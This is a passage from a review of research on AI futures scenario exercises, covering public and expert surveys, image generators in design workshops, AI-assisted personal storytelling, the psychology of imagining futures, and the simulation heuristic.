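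Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to choose technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and moderate changes. For AI, they recommend narrow applications such as self-driving or medical triage over "civilization-changing scenarios". This is good advice for a laboratory, but it excludes the futures that many AI exercises explore. No experimenter can simulate the "Fast" future from Washington, where jobs vanish across the economy. An experimenter could test one piece of it, such as whether people accept an AI system's decision about their unemployment benefits, but would learn little about how a government would cope with millions of such cases.

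### What one-line scenarios can measure

A scenario can be as short as a single sentence. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "improves our health", "is a family member" and "destroys humanity". They recruited 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and other respects. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on whether they would happen, how risky they were for that person, how useful they were, and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

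People most expected AI to drive cars on its own (+69), to be misused by criminals (+68) and to learn faster than humans (+61). They least expected it to help people have better relationships (−46). On average, they rated the statements as somewhat likely (+13), fairly risky (+35) and more negative than positive (−20).

Across the 71 statements, how much people expected a future was almost unrelated to how much they liked it (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). People rated a statement more positively when they found it more useful (a correlation of 0.90) and less risky (−0.80), and usefulness mattered somewhat more. So even with a one-line prompt, researchers can separate likelihood from desirability if they ask about each.

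But participants answered quickly, and half finished the whole survey in 9.8 minutes or less. The survey included 75 ratings, counting those of risk to society, which the researchers later dropped because they nearly duplicated the ratings of personal risk. A typical participant therefore averaged less than eight seconds per rating, even before subtracting the time spent on questions about personality and background. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured rapid judgements and learned little about the motives behind them.

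Some of the ratings are hard to interpret for this reason. The average personal risk was +42 for AI that "destroys humanity", but +58 for AI that decides on hiring, promotions and terminations, and +63 for AI that makes political decisions. Hardly anyone can think that a lost promotion is worse than extinction, so many participants probably gave extinction a lower rating because they thought it unlikely, while others may not have taken the statement seriously. If participants had read even a paragraph about how extinction might happen, a researcher could have asked them whether they found it unlikely or hadn't taken it seriously.

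*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts who rated the same statements. The table gives the average expectation for seven of the statements.

| In ten years, AI ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +39 | +87 |
| improves our health | +20 | +69 |
| is humorous | −18 | +44 |
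| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +60 |
| leads to personal loneliness | +26 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

The experts expected more from AI in general, averaging +25 against the public's +13, but they thought catastrophe and loss of control much less likely. They also rated the statements as less risky and more useful. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's.

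"Experts" is a loose label for this group, since only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and from published email addresses, and 87 lived in Germany or the Netherlands. Each person rated 15 statements, so each statement received on average about 25 expert ratings and 230 public ones. Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider spread of the experts' averages as a sign of more nuanced views. That may be partly true, but an average of 25 answers also varies by chance about three times as much as an average of 230. Chance could explain the 9-point gap on driverless cars, but the 56-point gap on "destroys humanity" is too large for that.

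Both papers date from 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to what people expect now, but the method is still a good way to choose subjects for a longer exercise. A statement on which the public and the experts disagreed is a better subject for a day's discussion than one that everybody rated the same. One example is "can no longer be controlled by humans", which the public leaned towards expecting and the experts leaned against.

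### What a picture settles that words leave open

A written scenario could be as short as "An AI system assigns the shifts at a care home." Readers can understand this without more detail, but an illustrator has to decide how old the staff are, whether the building is bright or shabby, and whether the nurse reading the schedule looks relieved or angry. The illustrator also has to choose how to show the AI, since software has no appearance. A robot at a desk suggests a machine with a mind of its own, while a laptop suggests ordinary office software. Any of these added details could influence whether participants talk about wages, dignity or robots.

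One solution is to leave the AI out of the illustrations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey about 45 tasks that people might hand over to AI agents. Each participant evaluated nine, one from each of nine areas of life and work. The researchers kept the descriptions similar in length, detail and tone, and added an AI-generated illustration to each. They changed only the activity in their instructions to the image generator, and the pictures showed that activity without the AI agent. They told participants that the pictures were AI-generated and didn't show real events.

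These precautions keep a menacing robot in one picture from distorting the comparison between tasks. The drawback is that a picture of a familiar activity with no AI in it may look much like the present. Every task had an illustration, so the survey can't show how the illustrations affected the answers.

To test whether pictures improve AI scenario exercises, a researcher would have to randomly assign one group to read a scenario and another to read the same text with a picture. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no such experiment, though older studies or journal articles may include one. Claims that pictures help currently rest on small workshops, most of them about other subjects.

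### Image generators in group sessions

An image generator turns a written description into a picture within seconds or minutes, so participants can object to what they see and ask for another version. Landscape architects have tried this with parks. For *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects*, Guridi, Hwang and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine young adults in California about improving a park in Los Angeles. The participants' families had immigrated, mostly from Mexico. One researcher asked questions while another typed descriptions into the generator. Participants illustrated a memory of a park, then an ideal public space, and finally changes to a photograph of the real park.

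Inaccurate pictures often led to better conversations than accurate ones. One woman couldn't name anything in a park that would reflect her Mexican heritage until a mural appeared in a picture and reminded her of her mother's stories. Another participant described a park with sports fields, and the generator jumbled them together. To correct it, she explained where each field had been, where she used to stand and where her aunt would have been. When the generator immediately produced an accurate picture of a playground, the participant said it was "exactly like this one" and added only that the sand had been yellower. Guridi and colleagues call such pictures "fake perfects", because they match the description and end the discussion.

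The researchers had also interviewed immigrants without pictures in 2023, and those people said more about activities than about the space itself. But those interviews involved other people and another site, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference. Some of the designers also worried that the first pictures had anchored the sessions. After seeing the first results, one struggled to get beyond colours and flags as ways to express an immigrant's ties to two places. Others noticed that the generator's parks looked idealised and American unless it started from a photograph, which is a serious fault in a project about what immigrants want.

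*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports similar results from a workshop in Montréal, where five groups of residents, designers and AI specialists used an image generator to design public spaces. The pictures helped participants exchange and refine ideas, but many looked polished without belonging to any particular place. The generator also had trouble with local architecture and with the needs of people with reduced mobility. A wheelchair user who could describe a ramp in an ordinary discussion may have to object to a picture of stairs when the session centres on images.

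*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) comes closest to an AI scenario exercise. In the study, six people with disabilities imagined a restaurant meal with a robot that could help them eat. Participants described scenes aloud, and an image generator drew each one in 30 to 45 seconds. They made a storyboard of six panels and then looked closely at nine moments, such as sharing a dish or waiting for food. Besides feeding people, the robots they imagined lifted a glass for a toast, carried plates at a buffet and took a bank card out of a wallet.

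Some participants said the tool made them hopeful and helped them think beyond the obvious. But it sometimes misrepresented what they could do or what help they needed. These mistakes could distract them from the robot, though they sometimes also gave them new ideas. Early in the session, participants tried again when a picture was wrong. Later they got tired and were less inclined to, so some of the last pictures may show what a participant tolerated rather than what they wanted. One woman described her scenes as the others did, but her poor eyesight made the pictures hard to see, so the researchers left the questions about the pictures out of her final interview.

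Kashyap and colleagues sensibly analysed what people said rather than the pictures, since the generator could add things nobody had requested and leave out things people had asked for. Other organisers should do the same rather than treat the pictures as a record of the group's views, because nobody can tell from a picture which details the group chose.

Some organisers want the image generator to make mistakes. AI+D Lab's *Futures Lenses* describes a five-day workshop for German design students in autumn 2024. Each group received an odd future, such as "calm", "inefficient", "selfish" or "spooky", and used deliberately vague or exaggerated instructions to distort pictures of everyday objects. The students then tried to explain the strange results. The "selfish" group produced a dining table for one and a teapot with two spouts, for hosts who don't want to compromise on tea. The lab didn't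 test whether the distortions gave students better ideas than drawing by hand would have. The approach suits the early part of an exercise, when people need to get away from their first idea, better than the part where they judge what is plausible.

Organisers can now also generate places that people can walk through on a screen. *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human Design* (2026) describes a 90-minute workshop with Marble, a World Labs tool that turns a written description into a three-dimensional space. Participants revised their worlds up to four times when the result didn't match what they meant. On Rahwan and colleagues' scale, these spaces lie between a picture and virtual reality. They have to contain even more invented detail than a picture, because every part that people can explore has to be filled.

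### Polished images and rough sketches

Designers call it fixation when someone gets stuck on one line of thinking and a narrow set of ideas. In a 2024 experiment described in *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked people to come up with an avatar for a chatbot. Participants who used an image generator showed more fixation and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or worked without help.

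*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), which reports the experiment, suggests that the generated pictures' high level of detail may have led people to conform to what they saw. Earlier design research also found that polished images cause more fixation than rough sketches. But the 2024 experiment didn't test this explanation, because it compared a generator with a search engine and with no help, not polished pictures with rough ones. Participants may instead have got stuck because many of them copied keywords from their instructions into the generator, so the pictures were based on the wording they had started with.

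Lin and colleagues heard a similar complaint when they spent a day with seven professional designers at a large car company. The designers said AI-generated pictures looked "too complete" and that they could only accept or discard them. So the researchers built Inkspire, a tool that converts each generated picture back into a faint sketch that the designer can keep drawing over. Users reported more inspiration and explored more ideas than with a standard tool that turned sketches into pictures. Inkspire also suggested analogies, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car, and generated a new design after every pen stroke. Any of these features could explain the results, so the study is only indirect evidence for the value of rough images.

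The evidence that polish itself causes fixation is suggestive, and it comes from people who were designing objects. Participants in a scenario exercise have a different task, but the risk is similar. A group that sees one photorealistic street full of delivery robots may spend the afternoon discussing delivery robots. An organiser can reduce that risk with little effort by asking people to describe the future before they see any pictures, then showing them several rough pictures of conflicting futures.

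### Stories about the participant's own life

A picture shows everyone the same future, but a story can be about the participant's own life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives as if some event had happened, and tests whether this makes them feel closer to that future. Neither of its two experiments was about AI futures. One dealt with cuts to science funding in the United States and the other with a cyberattack on satellites.

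A participant first fills in a form about their life, and the system turns the answers into a profile. Four AI agents, all running on a small OpenAI language model, then divide up the work:

- The Initializer writes how the event begins for this particular person. The participant sees this opening and continues the story from there.
- The Predictor works out how the event would affect the person.
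- The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot.
- The Autocompleter suggests the next few words when the participant pauses. The participant can accept, change or ignore them.

Early testers objected when the Autocompleter finished a sentence such as "I was ..." with a feeling they didn't have, so the researchers instructed it not to describe the writer's thoughts or emotions. In the experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions, about 17 percent. The accepted suggestions mostly added settings and physical detail, while the participants wrote about what they thought and felt.

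Unlike the workshops with pictures, the first experiment randomly assigned participants, 1,007 American adults, to one of three groups. One group of 333 spent about six minutes writing with the system about a specialist's appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group of 331 read a vignette about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy. The remaining 343 used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The researchers used the vignette group to compare the system with an ordinary persuasive story, and the unrelated stories to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of writing with an AI.

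Of the 894 participants in the second experiment, 298 wrote for about seven minutes about a satellite attack that disrupted their day, 303 read a NATO workshop's scenario about the everyday consequences of such an attack, and 293 wrote the unrelated stories.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about policy and about psychological closeness, meaning how near and relevant to their own life the issue felt. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the group that wrote about the issue scored than each control group.

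| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who read the vignette. A difference of 0.80 would make it about 79 percent.

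The first comparison with a vignette is slightly biased in the system's favour. One of the two closeness questions was whether people could imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them personally. The writers had just spent six minutes doing that, while the readers had read about a successful treatment. But in the second experiment both groups dealt with a satellite attack, and the difference was almost the same. That makes it much more likely that writing a personal story makes an issue feel closer than reading about it does.

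Closeness changed people's policy views far more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had settled opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the differences in people's attitudes to it (3.9 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for satellites). In the first experiment, the stories shifted the attitudes of people who knew little about science funding by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, but had almost no effect on everyone else.

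The questions may also explain part of the gap. The first experiment measured attitudes with only two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about a long wait for a doctor gives participants no reason to raise that estimate. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote seven new questions about the importance of satellite security, spending on it and opposition to cuts. They considered several other explanations and still favour the one about settled opinions, but they can't confirm it because they didn't vary how settled people's opinions were.

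Participants' comments show some problems with vivid stories. Some people said the 14-month wait helped them imagine the problem, while others said it was why they didn't believe it. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the first experiment, about 13 percent of the substantive complaints were that participants had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of policy. The system also invented details about people's lives, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

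A similar tool could help someone picture the "Slow" future from Washington, in which people gradually lose hours and steady contracts. It is hard to guess whether it would change their policy views. AI is constantly in the news, like science funding, but few people have firm opinions about how unemployment insurance should work if contracts get shorter. The researchers also tested only bad futures and measured people's answers immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long the closeness lasts.

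Personal stories also make the influence of the experimenter's own vision harder to spot. Whoever sets up the system chooses the event and how strongly the agents steer the story towards it, but the participant experiences the result as a story about their own life. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented danger feel close. Even an honest organiser should be careful with the answers, because neither experiment measured how likely participants thought the event was, and a person can feel very close to a satellite attack without expecting one.

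## What people draw on when they imagine an AI future

Participants fill the gaps in a prompt with what they already know. If a prompt describes a care home where an AI system assigns the shifts, a participant might picture their grandmother's care home, a manager from an old job and a robot from a film. Psychologists have studied this kind of imagining mostly for ordinary events in people's own lives, but their findings help explain why people describe some AI futures in detail and others hardly at all.

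### Building a scene from memory

Psychologists use the term episodic future thinking for imagining a specific event that might happen to oneself. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review of the research, describes a prominent explanation called the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people can recombine details from several past experiences into an event that has never happened. Someone who has never met an AI tutor can imagine one by combining memories of a classroom, a patient teacher and the voice of a phone assistant.

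*Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults’ episodic simulation* summarises several kinds of evidence that connect remembering with imagining. Both rely largely on the same brain regions, and damage to the medial temporal lobe affects both. Older adults give fewer vivid details and more general facts than younger adults, whether they describe a past event or a future one. This connection leaves some things unexplained, such as why patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, part of that lobe, also have great trouble finding their way around.

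When researchers give people a single word and ask them to imagine a future event, they tend to picture themselves in familiar settings with familiar people, according to *Attention and working memory*. But people can also use general knowledge to work out how a situation might develop, without recalling any particular occasion. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* argues from studies of neurodegenerative disease that even memories of specific events depend heavily on such knowledge. Few people have lived through anything like an advanced AI future, so to imagine one they probably have to rely on general knowledge more than usual, including what they have picked up from news reports and films.

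People can imagine an event without picturing it. *Episodic representation* (Andonovski, 2022) argues that people build mental models, which are simplified but keep the relations between the parts. For example, someone with a model of the main road from the White House to the Capitol, with the Old Post Office in between, can conclude that they will pass the post office even if they can't picture the building. People can also run a model of events forward in time, step by step, to see where it leads, which is called mental simulation.

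Mental models typically cover one limited area and omit its connections to everything else. A nurse can imagine a patient going through a hospital where an app does the interpreting, and may notice that nobody is there to explain the consent form. But the nurse's mental model won't include the app's maker or the insurer that wants the app's recordings. A group has to add those deliberately, which is one reason to use a Futures Wheel.

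Participants can also draw on what is around them. *Instant Futures*, an experimental study of science fiction and imagined near futures, describes a theory by the psychologists Zittoun and Gillespie in which something triggers a person to mentally leave the present, imagine with the help of various resources, and then return. These resources include other people and objects in the room as well as memories, so an organiser can add to them.

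### Futures without a precedent

Climate planners, like AI planners, need people to think about situations that nobody has experienced. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) ask why some climate scenarios guide decisions while others change nothing, however sophisticated their modelling. They propose four conditions that may explain the difference. The table applies these conditions to an invented example in which a central bank plans for a day when the AI systems of several commercial banks all sell the same bonds.

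| Condition | What it means | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | People can assemble the future as a series of events and examine it. | Staff can follow the first hour of selling from their own desks. |
| Narrative scaffolding | Causes connect the events in order, with clear turning points. | Falling prices trigger more sales until one bank can't make its payments. |
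| Social stabilisation | A group discusses and rehearses the future until its members share a version of it, even if they still disagree. | The central bank repeats the drill every year and keeps a record of disputes. |
| Cultural legitimation | The future fits what the institution or community considers realistic and responsible. | Directors treat AI trading as a threat to financial stability and not as an IT problem. |

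People can simulate a future that has no precedent by combining pieces of experience with scientific knowledge, the output of models and causal rules supplied by others. But Pendleton and colleagues expect this to be harder than following a familiar script, especially when change is abrupt. They therefore advise organisers to set out the causal steps and thresholds before adding many numbers. Pierre Wack came to a similar view at Shell, where he thought a set of scenarios would be "like water on a stone" unless it changed how managers pictured the world.

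When people use past events to imagine a future, they also carry over assumptions from those events. In Washington's "Fast" scenario, jobs vanish faster than new ones appear. Nobody has lived through an economy like that, so people may rely on something many of them do remember, such as a factory closing. They may then propose retraining, because the workers they remember could look for jobs elsewhere. A facilitator can ask what still worked in the remembered case and whether it would still work in the scenario.

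Pendleton and colleagues acknowledge a danger built into the framework. People can easily construct a future that has little evidence behind it, and that ease may affect how probable they think it is. They compare this to a magic trick, where spectators miss the sleight of hand because they are following the sequence they expect. One safeguard is to label which parts of a scenario come from observation, which from a model and which from imagination.

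The framework as a whole is still a proposal, and Pendleton and colleagues say that researchers still have to test the connections between its parts. The best evidence concerns individuals. Brief exercises that prompt people for specific details lead them to imagine later events in more detail, and imagining climate-related events can increase both perceived risk and environmentally friendly behaviour. It is much harder to tell whether a bank or a ministry acts differently afterwards, because mandates, budgets and superiors also influence what its staff do.

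### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The most direct evidence about what people draw on when they imagine an AI future comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after (October 2024 to February 2025). They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT.

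Vicsek and Pinter interviewed students for 30 to 60 minutes about AI and robots 50 to 100 years in the future. They asked the students to imagine a negative and a positive future, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected. The separate questions distinguish what people can imagine from what they think will happen.

Students easily imagined negative futures, including robot uprisings, rule by machines, people no longer being needed, and people cut off from one another. One student's scenario began with a city in flames and a war against robots, went on to a robot dictatorship, and ended with humans living in smaller civilisations. The student suspected that this came from a film but couldn't remember which.

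The descriptions of positive futures were mostly shorter and more abstract. One student said healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer, without describing how. Others imagined voice-controlled homes, or robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. The most common theme was ease. Some students did describe a good future in detail, but many of these worlds differed little from the present in technology or social organisation. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the positive one was. Some of the smaller group seem to have been expressing a wish. One said a good future was easier to imagine partly because "I want it to happen".

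### Where the plots come from

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked the genre. *Terminator* and *The Matrix* came up often. Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of the eight brought it up anyway. Others knew the plots from jokes and conversations. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

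Vicsek and Pinter conclude that these films give people ready-made roles, turning points and endings. They argue that people can develop dark futures with AI much more easily than good ones because their culture provides more dark plots, and they call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap". Their students could name only a few positive examples from science fiction, including *Her* and *Star Wars*. On this account, people who struggle to describe a good future may want one as much as anyone else but lack a story to build it from.

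The explanation is plausible, but a reference to a film is weaker evidence than it looks. A student may think of a robot war first and then mention *Terminator* because the interviewer will know it. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, and one answered the question about a negative future with "Like the Matrix!" The interviewer learns less from that answer than from a description of a robot washing dishes, because the student might have been able to continue for ten minutes or might have had nothing in mind beyond the title. Vicsek and Pinter judged how vivid the descriptions were by reading and coding the transcripts. Counting specific details, as memory researchers do, would have shown more clearly how large the gap was.

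The futures students could picture also differed considerably from the ones they expected. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. Students typically placed the very negative futures 100 to 200 years away and considered them only partly feasible. They found robots that make daily life easier more achievable. A few students had reacted against the films and become more positive about AI.

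Vicsek and Pinter think this is politically harmful. People who place a danger two centuries away have little reason to act on it now, and dramatic plots may distract them from bias, false information and lost jobs. The second half of that argument assumes that losing control of AI is a remote danger. Interviews with students can't establish this, and *AI 2027* contradicts it. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, which supports the opposite worry. An organiser who presents a loss-of-control scenario should therefore explain each step, because participants may otherwise judge it by the film it reminds them of.

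In an earlier study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) call instead for more realistic stories about AI. They interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell. The scholars thought the positive ones presented AI as a cure-all or as magic, and the negative ones as a superintelligence that takes over or as a threat to people's jobs and safety. They said stories about ordinary matters such as gardening, friendship and caring for the elderly were missing. Vicsek and Pinter want stories to be more ambitious as well as realistic. The interviews with students support them, since the students could already imagine help with the housework but not a society that works differently.

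### What changed after ChatGPT

In the first wave, many students had no direct experience of advanced AI. Several knew only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and students often drew mainly on science fiction. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney or similar tools. They relied less on films and talked more about false information, jobs and unfair decisions by AI. First-wave students had often assumed that AI would not be truly creative in the foreseeable future. That assumption had largely disappeared by the second wave, and some students worried about AI moving into the arts.

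Personal experience with AI also gave students more material for positive futures, though many still found them hard to imagine. Using AI didn't always weaken the films' influence. Some students thought it showed the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently.

People who remember using AI would plausibly build on those memories. But the two waves consisted of different students, and news coverage of AI changed along with their experience of it. To separate the effect of experience from that of news coverage, a researcher would have to compare heavy and light users at the same time, or give some people access to a new system before the interview.

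The sample also limits the conclusions, because it consisted of 60 young, educated people in one capital. Vicsek and Pinter suggest these participants have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people. They argue that the findings may extend beyond Hungary because Hungarians mostly watch Western science fiction. That argument is fair for other countries where the same films dominate, but not for the whole world.

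### People who build AI

If people imagine futures from what they know, those who work on AI should have more to draw on. Between autumn 2018 and summer 2019, Hautala and Heino interviewed 35 people who worked or studied in AI and robotics. They asked about the best, worst and likely futures and, in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (2023), sorted the answers into three ranges.

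| Best future | Worst future | Where the likely future falls |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over routine work, and people have time for meaningful lives. | AI controls or destroys humanity. | Nearer the best |
| People and AI create innovations together in a democratic, sustainable society. | Inequality grows, and people depend on technology or fear it. | In between |
| Power is dispersed, and the economy is sustainable. | A few corporations control AI and its data. | Nearer the worst |

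The practitioners described the first range most vaguely, at both ends. Two of them spoke of a "Matrix-like" world, as the Hungarian students did. The practitioners gave more detail on subjects closer to practical applications, such as medical research, food production and transport. They described good futures in detail too, which fits the idea that people need material more than they need optimism. Still, one robotics student's example was a fridge that sends the grocery store a record of what its owner has eaten, which is no more radical than a voice-controlled home in Budapest.

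Their fears also reflected their experience. Many worked in small companies or universities and felt powerless against the corporations that held most of the data, and the bad future they thought likely was one of concentrated power. Hautala and Heino suggest that the people who described the destruction of humanity may have been hopeful because the alternative they imagined was so terrible. It seems just as possible that they thought such a vague catastrophe unlikely because they couldn't see how it would happen.

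Practitioners' expertise didn't help them much with timing. They generally thought that AI would match human intelligence, but their estimates of when ranged from 15 to 300 years away, and they didn't foresee how quickly tools such as ChatGPT would spread. Hautala and Heino think this is partly because the practitioners worked far from the leading companies and couldn't see how far the technology had come.

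### An hour on a good future in Berlin

A workshop in Berlin on 8 May 2026 pushed participants harder to imagine a good future. SCRIPTS, a research cluster that studies liberal societies, organised it with a science fiction bookshop. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), 17 people split into three groups, which had to write a dystopia, a utopia and something in between. Each group had a science fiction expert as a coach, and the scenarios had to be concrete and plausible.

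*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes the work of the utopian group, which Hermann, a political scientist, coached. Hermann was sceptical at first, because positive visions in earlier workshops had tended towards flying cars or assumed that well-informed people automatically make the right decisions. The five participants first listed what they wanted from AI, including fairer healthcare, more time for discussion in schools and assistants that help citizens deal with public offices. They also wanted a ban on business models whose algorithms divide society. Then they invented a teenager called Kai and outlined a typical day in Kai's life on a flipchart.

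The group was enthusiastic. One participant had never thought so positively about the future and called this the most important insight of the workshop. According to the organisers' account, before the group could sketch a pleasant day, it had to imagine breaking up monopolies, putting technology companies' profits into public hands and introducing a basic income. Few of the students in Budapest had described such changes to how a society works.

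Kai, a teenage character, probably helped keep the discussion concrete, because every adult in the group could draw on memories of a teenager's daily routine, school, friends and home. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (2026) reports a similar effect in another workshop, where backstories with named characters and shared routines kept the discussion from becoming abstract. One participant said that even when ideas felt silly, the group argued about them "in a very realistic manner".

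The Berlin result, though, rests on a coach's account of how the five people in his or her group reacted to an hour of scenario-building. Nobody measured their hopes before and after or checked whether the mood lasted. Participants had volunteered, and the announcement, SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026), had invited people from the science fiction community. Feeling hopeful about a future also doesn't make it plausible. In the group's scenario, a skate park goes up in record time because AI has removed the bureaucracy, but a city would still need land, money and neighbours willing to accept the noise.

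The gap also persisted in Berlin, where the utopia was "perhaps the hardest to construct" of the three scenarios, according to SCRIPTS. The dystopian group got laughter and applause for a story that began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended at an Olympic ceremony where the audience watched screens because Berlin had failed to get the Games.

### Is the gap in people or in the question?

The students in Budapest and the utopian group in Berlin had very different tasks. Each student answered alone, in an interview that also covered several other subjects, and had to imagine a world 50 to 100 years away. The Berlin group had other people's ideas, a coach, an hour to work on one future and a horizon of only ten years. Any of these differences could have made it easier for the Berlin group to describe a good future. A short horizon lets people keep most of the world they remember and change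 a few things.

Research on how people imagine their country's future suggests that the gap has causes other than AI. In many Western studies, people expect mostly good things for themselves and mostly bad things for their nation. *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* found the same pessimism about the nation's future among people in Britain. The stories about chatbots that Kieslich and colleagues collected in the United States fit this pattern, since they often described benefits to individuals but rarely to society. The Budapest interviews fit it too, since the good futures were often about a comfortable home and the bad ones about the fate of humanity.

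But the pattern isn't universal. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 226 students and 220 other adults in China to imagine events in either their own future or their country's. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the non-students rated national events 10 to 15 years away at 5.79 on average and personal ones at 5.74. The students' averages were 5.67 and 5.36, and neither group showed a significant overall difference between the two kinds of future. Earlier researchers have attributed such optimism to national identity, satisfaction with the country's condition and positive news coverage. If they are right, the stories around people do matter, as Vicsek and Pinter argue, but those stories include news coverage as well as films.

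People differ in their idea of a good society. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) cites a study in which utopias based on science and technology were more common in China and Australia than in Britain and the United States. So when interviewers ask for a good future "with AI and robots", they may be asking for something further from some people's idea of utopia than from others'.

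The wording of a question also affects which memories people draw on. Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025), in *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, asked 862 Americans and 686 Chinese people for events from their nation's past and future. When Americans listed events that had shaped the nation, an average of 66 percent were positive, compared with only 28 percent when they listed events from the past year and from ten or more years ago.

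Asking people for their fears may bring out more material than asking for their hopes, and Vicsek and Pinter's interviews did both. Yao and colleagues didn't vary their question about the future, but the earlier studies they reviewed offer a hint. In four of them, researchers asked Western participants for events that excited or worried them, or for positive and negative events, and in all four the participants imagined a dark future for their country. In another, researchers asked Americans simply to list future events, and the answers leaned neither positive nor negative. Yao and colleagues also asked for events without specifying good or bad ones, and about half of the Americans' answers were positive. These studies differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

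Most likely, people in many Western countries have fewer detailed stories about good futures than about bad ones, and a question that gives little detail makes the shortage look worse than it is. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to imagine a good or a bad AI future, 10 or 100 years away, with or without a character such as Kai, and then counting the details in their answers. If the character and the shorter horizon closed most of the gap between good and bad futures, the way the question is usually asked would explain much of that gap.

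Organisers can give the good future more time and structure without waiting for that experiment. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group chooses a desirable future and works backwards from it. They add that people disagree about what is desirable, and that a vision presented as good for everyone may mainly suit the wealthy. In the workshop described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), participants described desirable futures ten years ahead, the values behind them and the part AI would play. The organisers chose not to seek consensus because pressure to agree can silence minority views.

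## How imagining an event changes its judged probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who imagine or explain an event often come to think it more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Few of these experiments dealt with AI, but they suggest that taking part in a scenario exercise may change how likely participants say an AI future is when the organiser asks them afterwards.

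### The simulation heuristic

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) extended this idea to events that people have to imagine because they can't remember any examples. They compared the process to running a computer model. A person starts from a situation, lets it develop in the mind, and notices how easily it leads to a given outcome. The person judges the outcome likely if it follows easily and unlikely if it requires strange coincidences.

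Judging an event's probability by how easy it is to imagine is often reasonable, because common events tend to be easy to imagine. It misleads people when the event is easy to imagine for another reason, such as having seen it in a film or heard a skilled facilitator describe it.

Kahneman and Tversky studied which changes people find easy to imagine. They gave students a story about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car, and asked them to complete "If only ...". In one version, Jones had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route, and 33 students changed the route in their first answer while 2 changed the time. In the other version, he had left early and taken his regular route, and 8 students changed the route while 16 changed the time. Nobody wrote that Jones could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would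 have saved him. The students mostly replaced something unusual with something normal, which Kahneman and Tversky call a "downhill" change.

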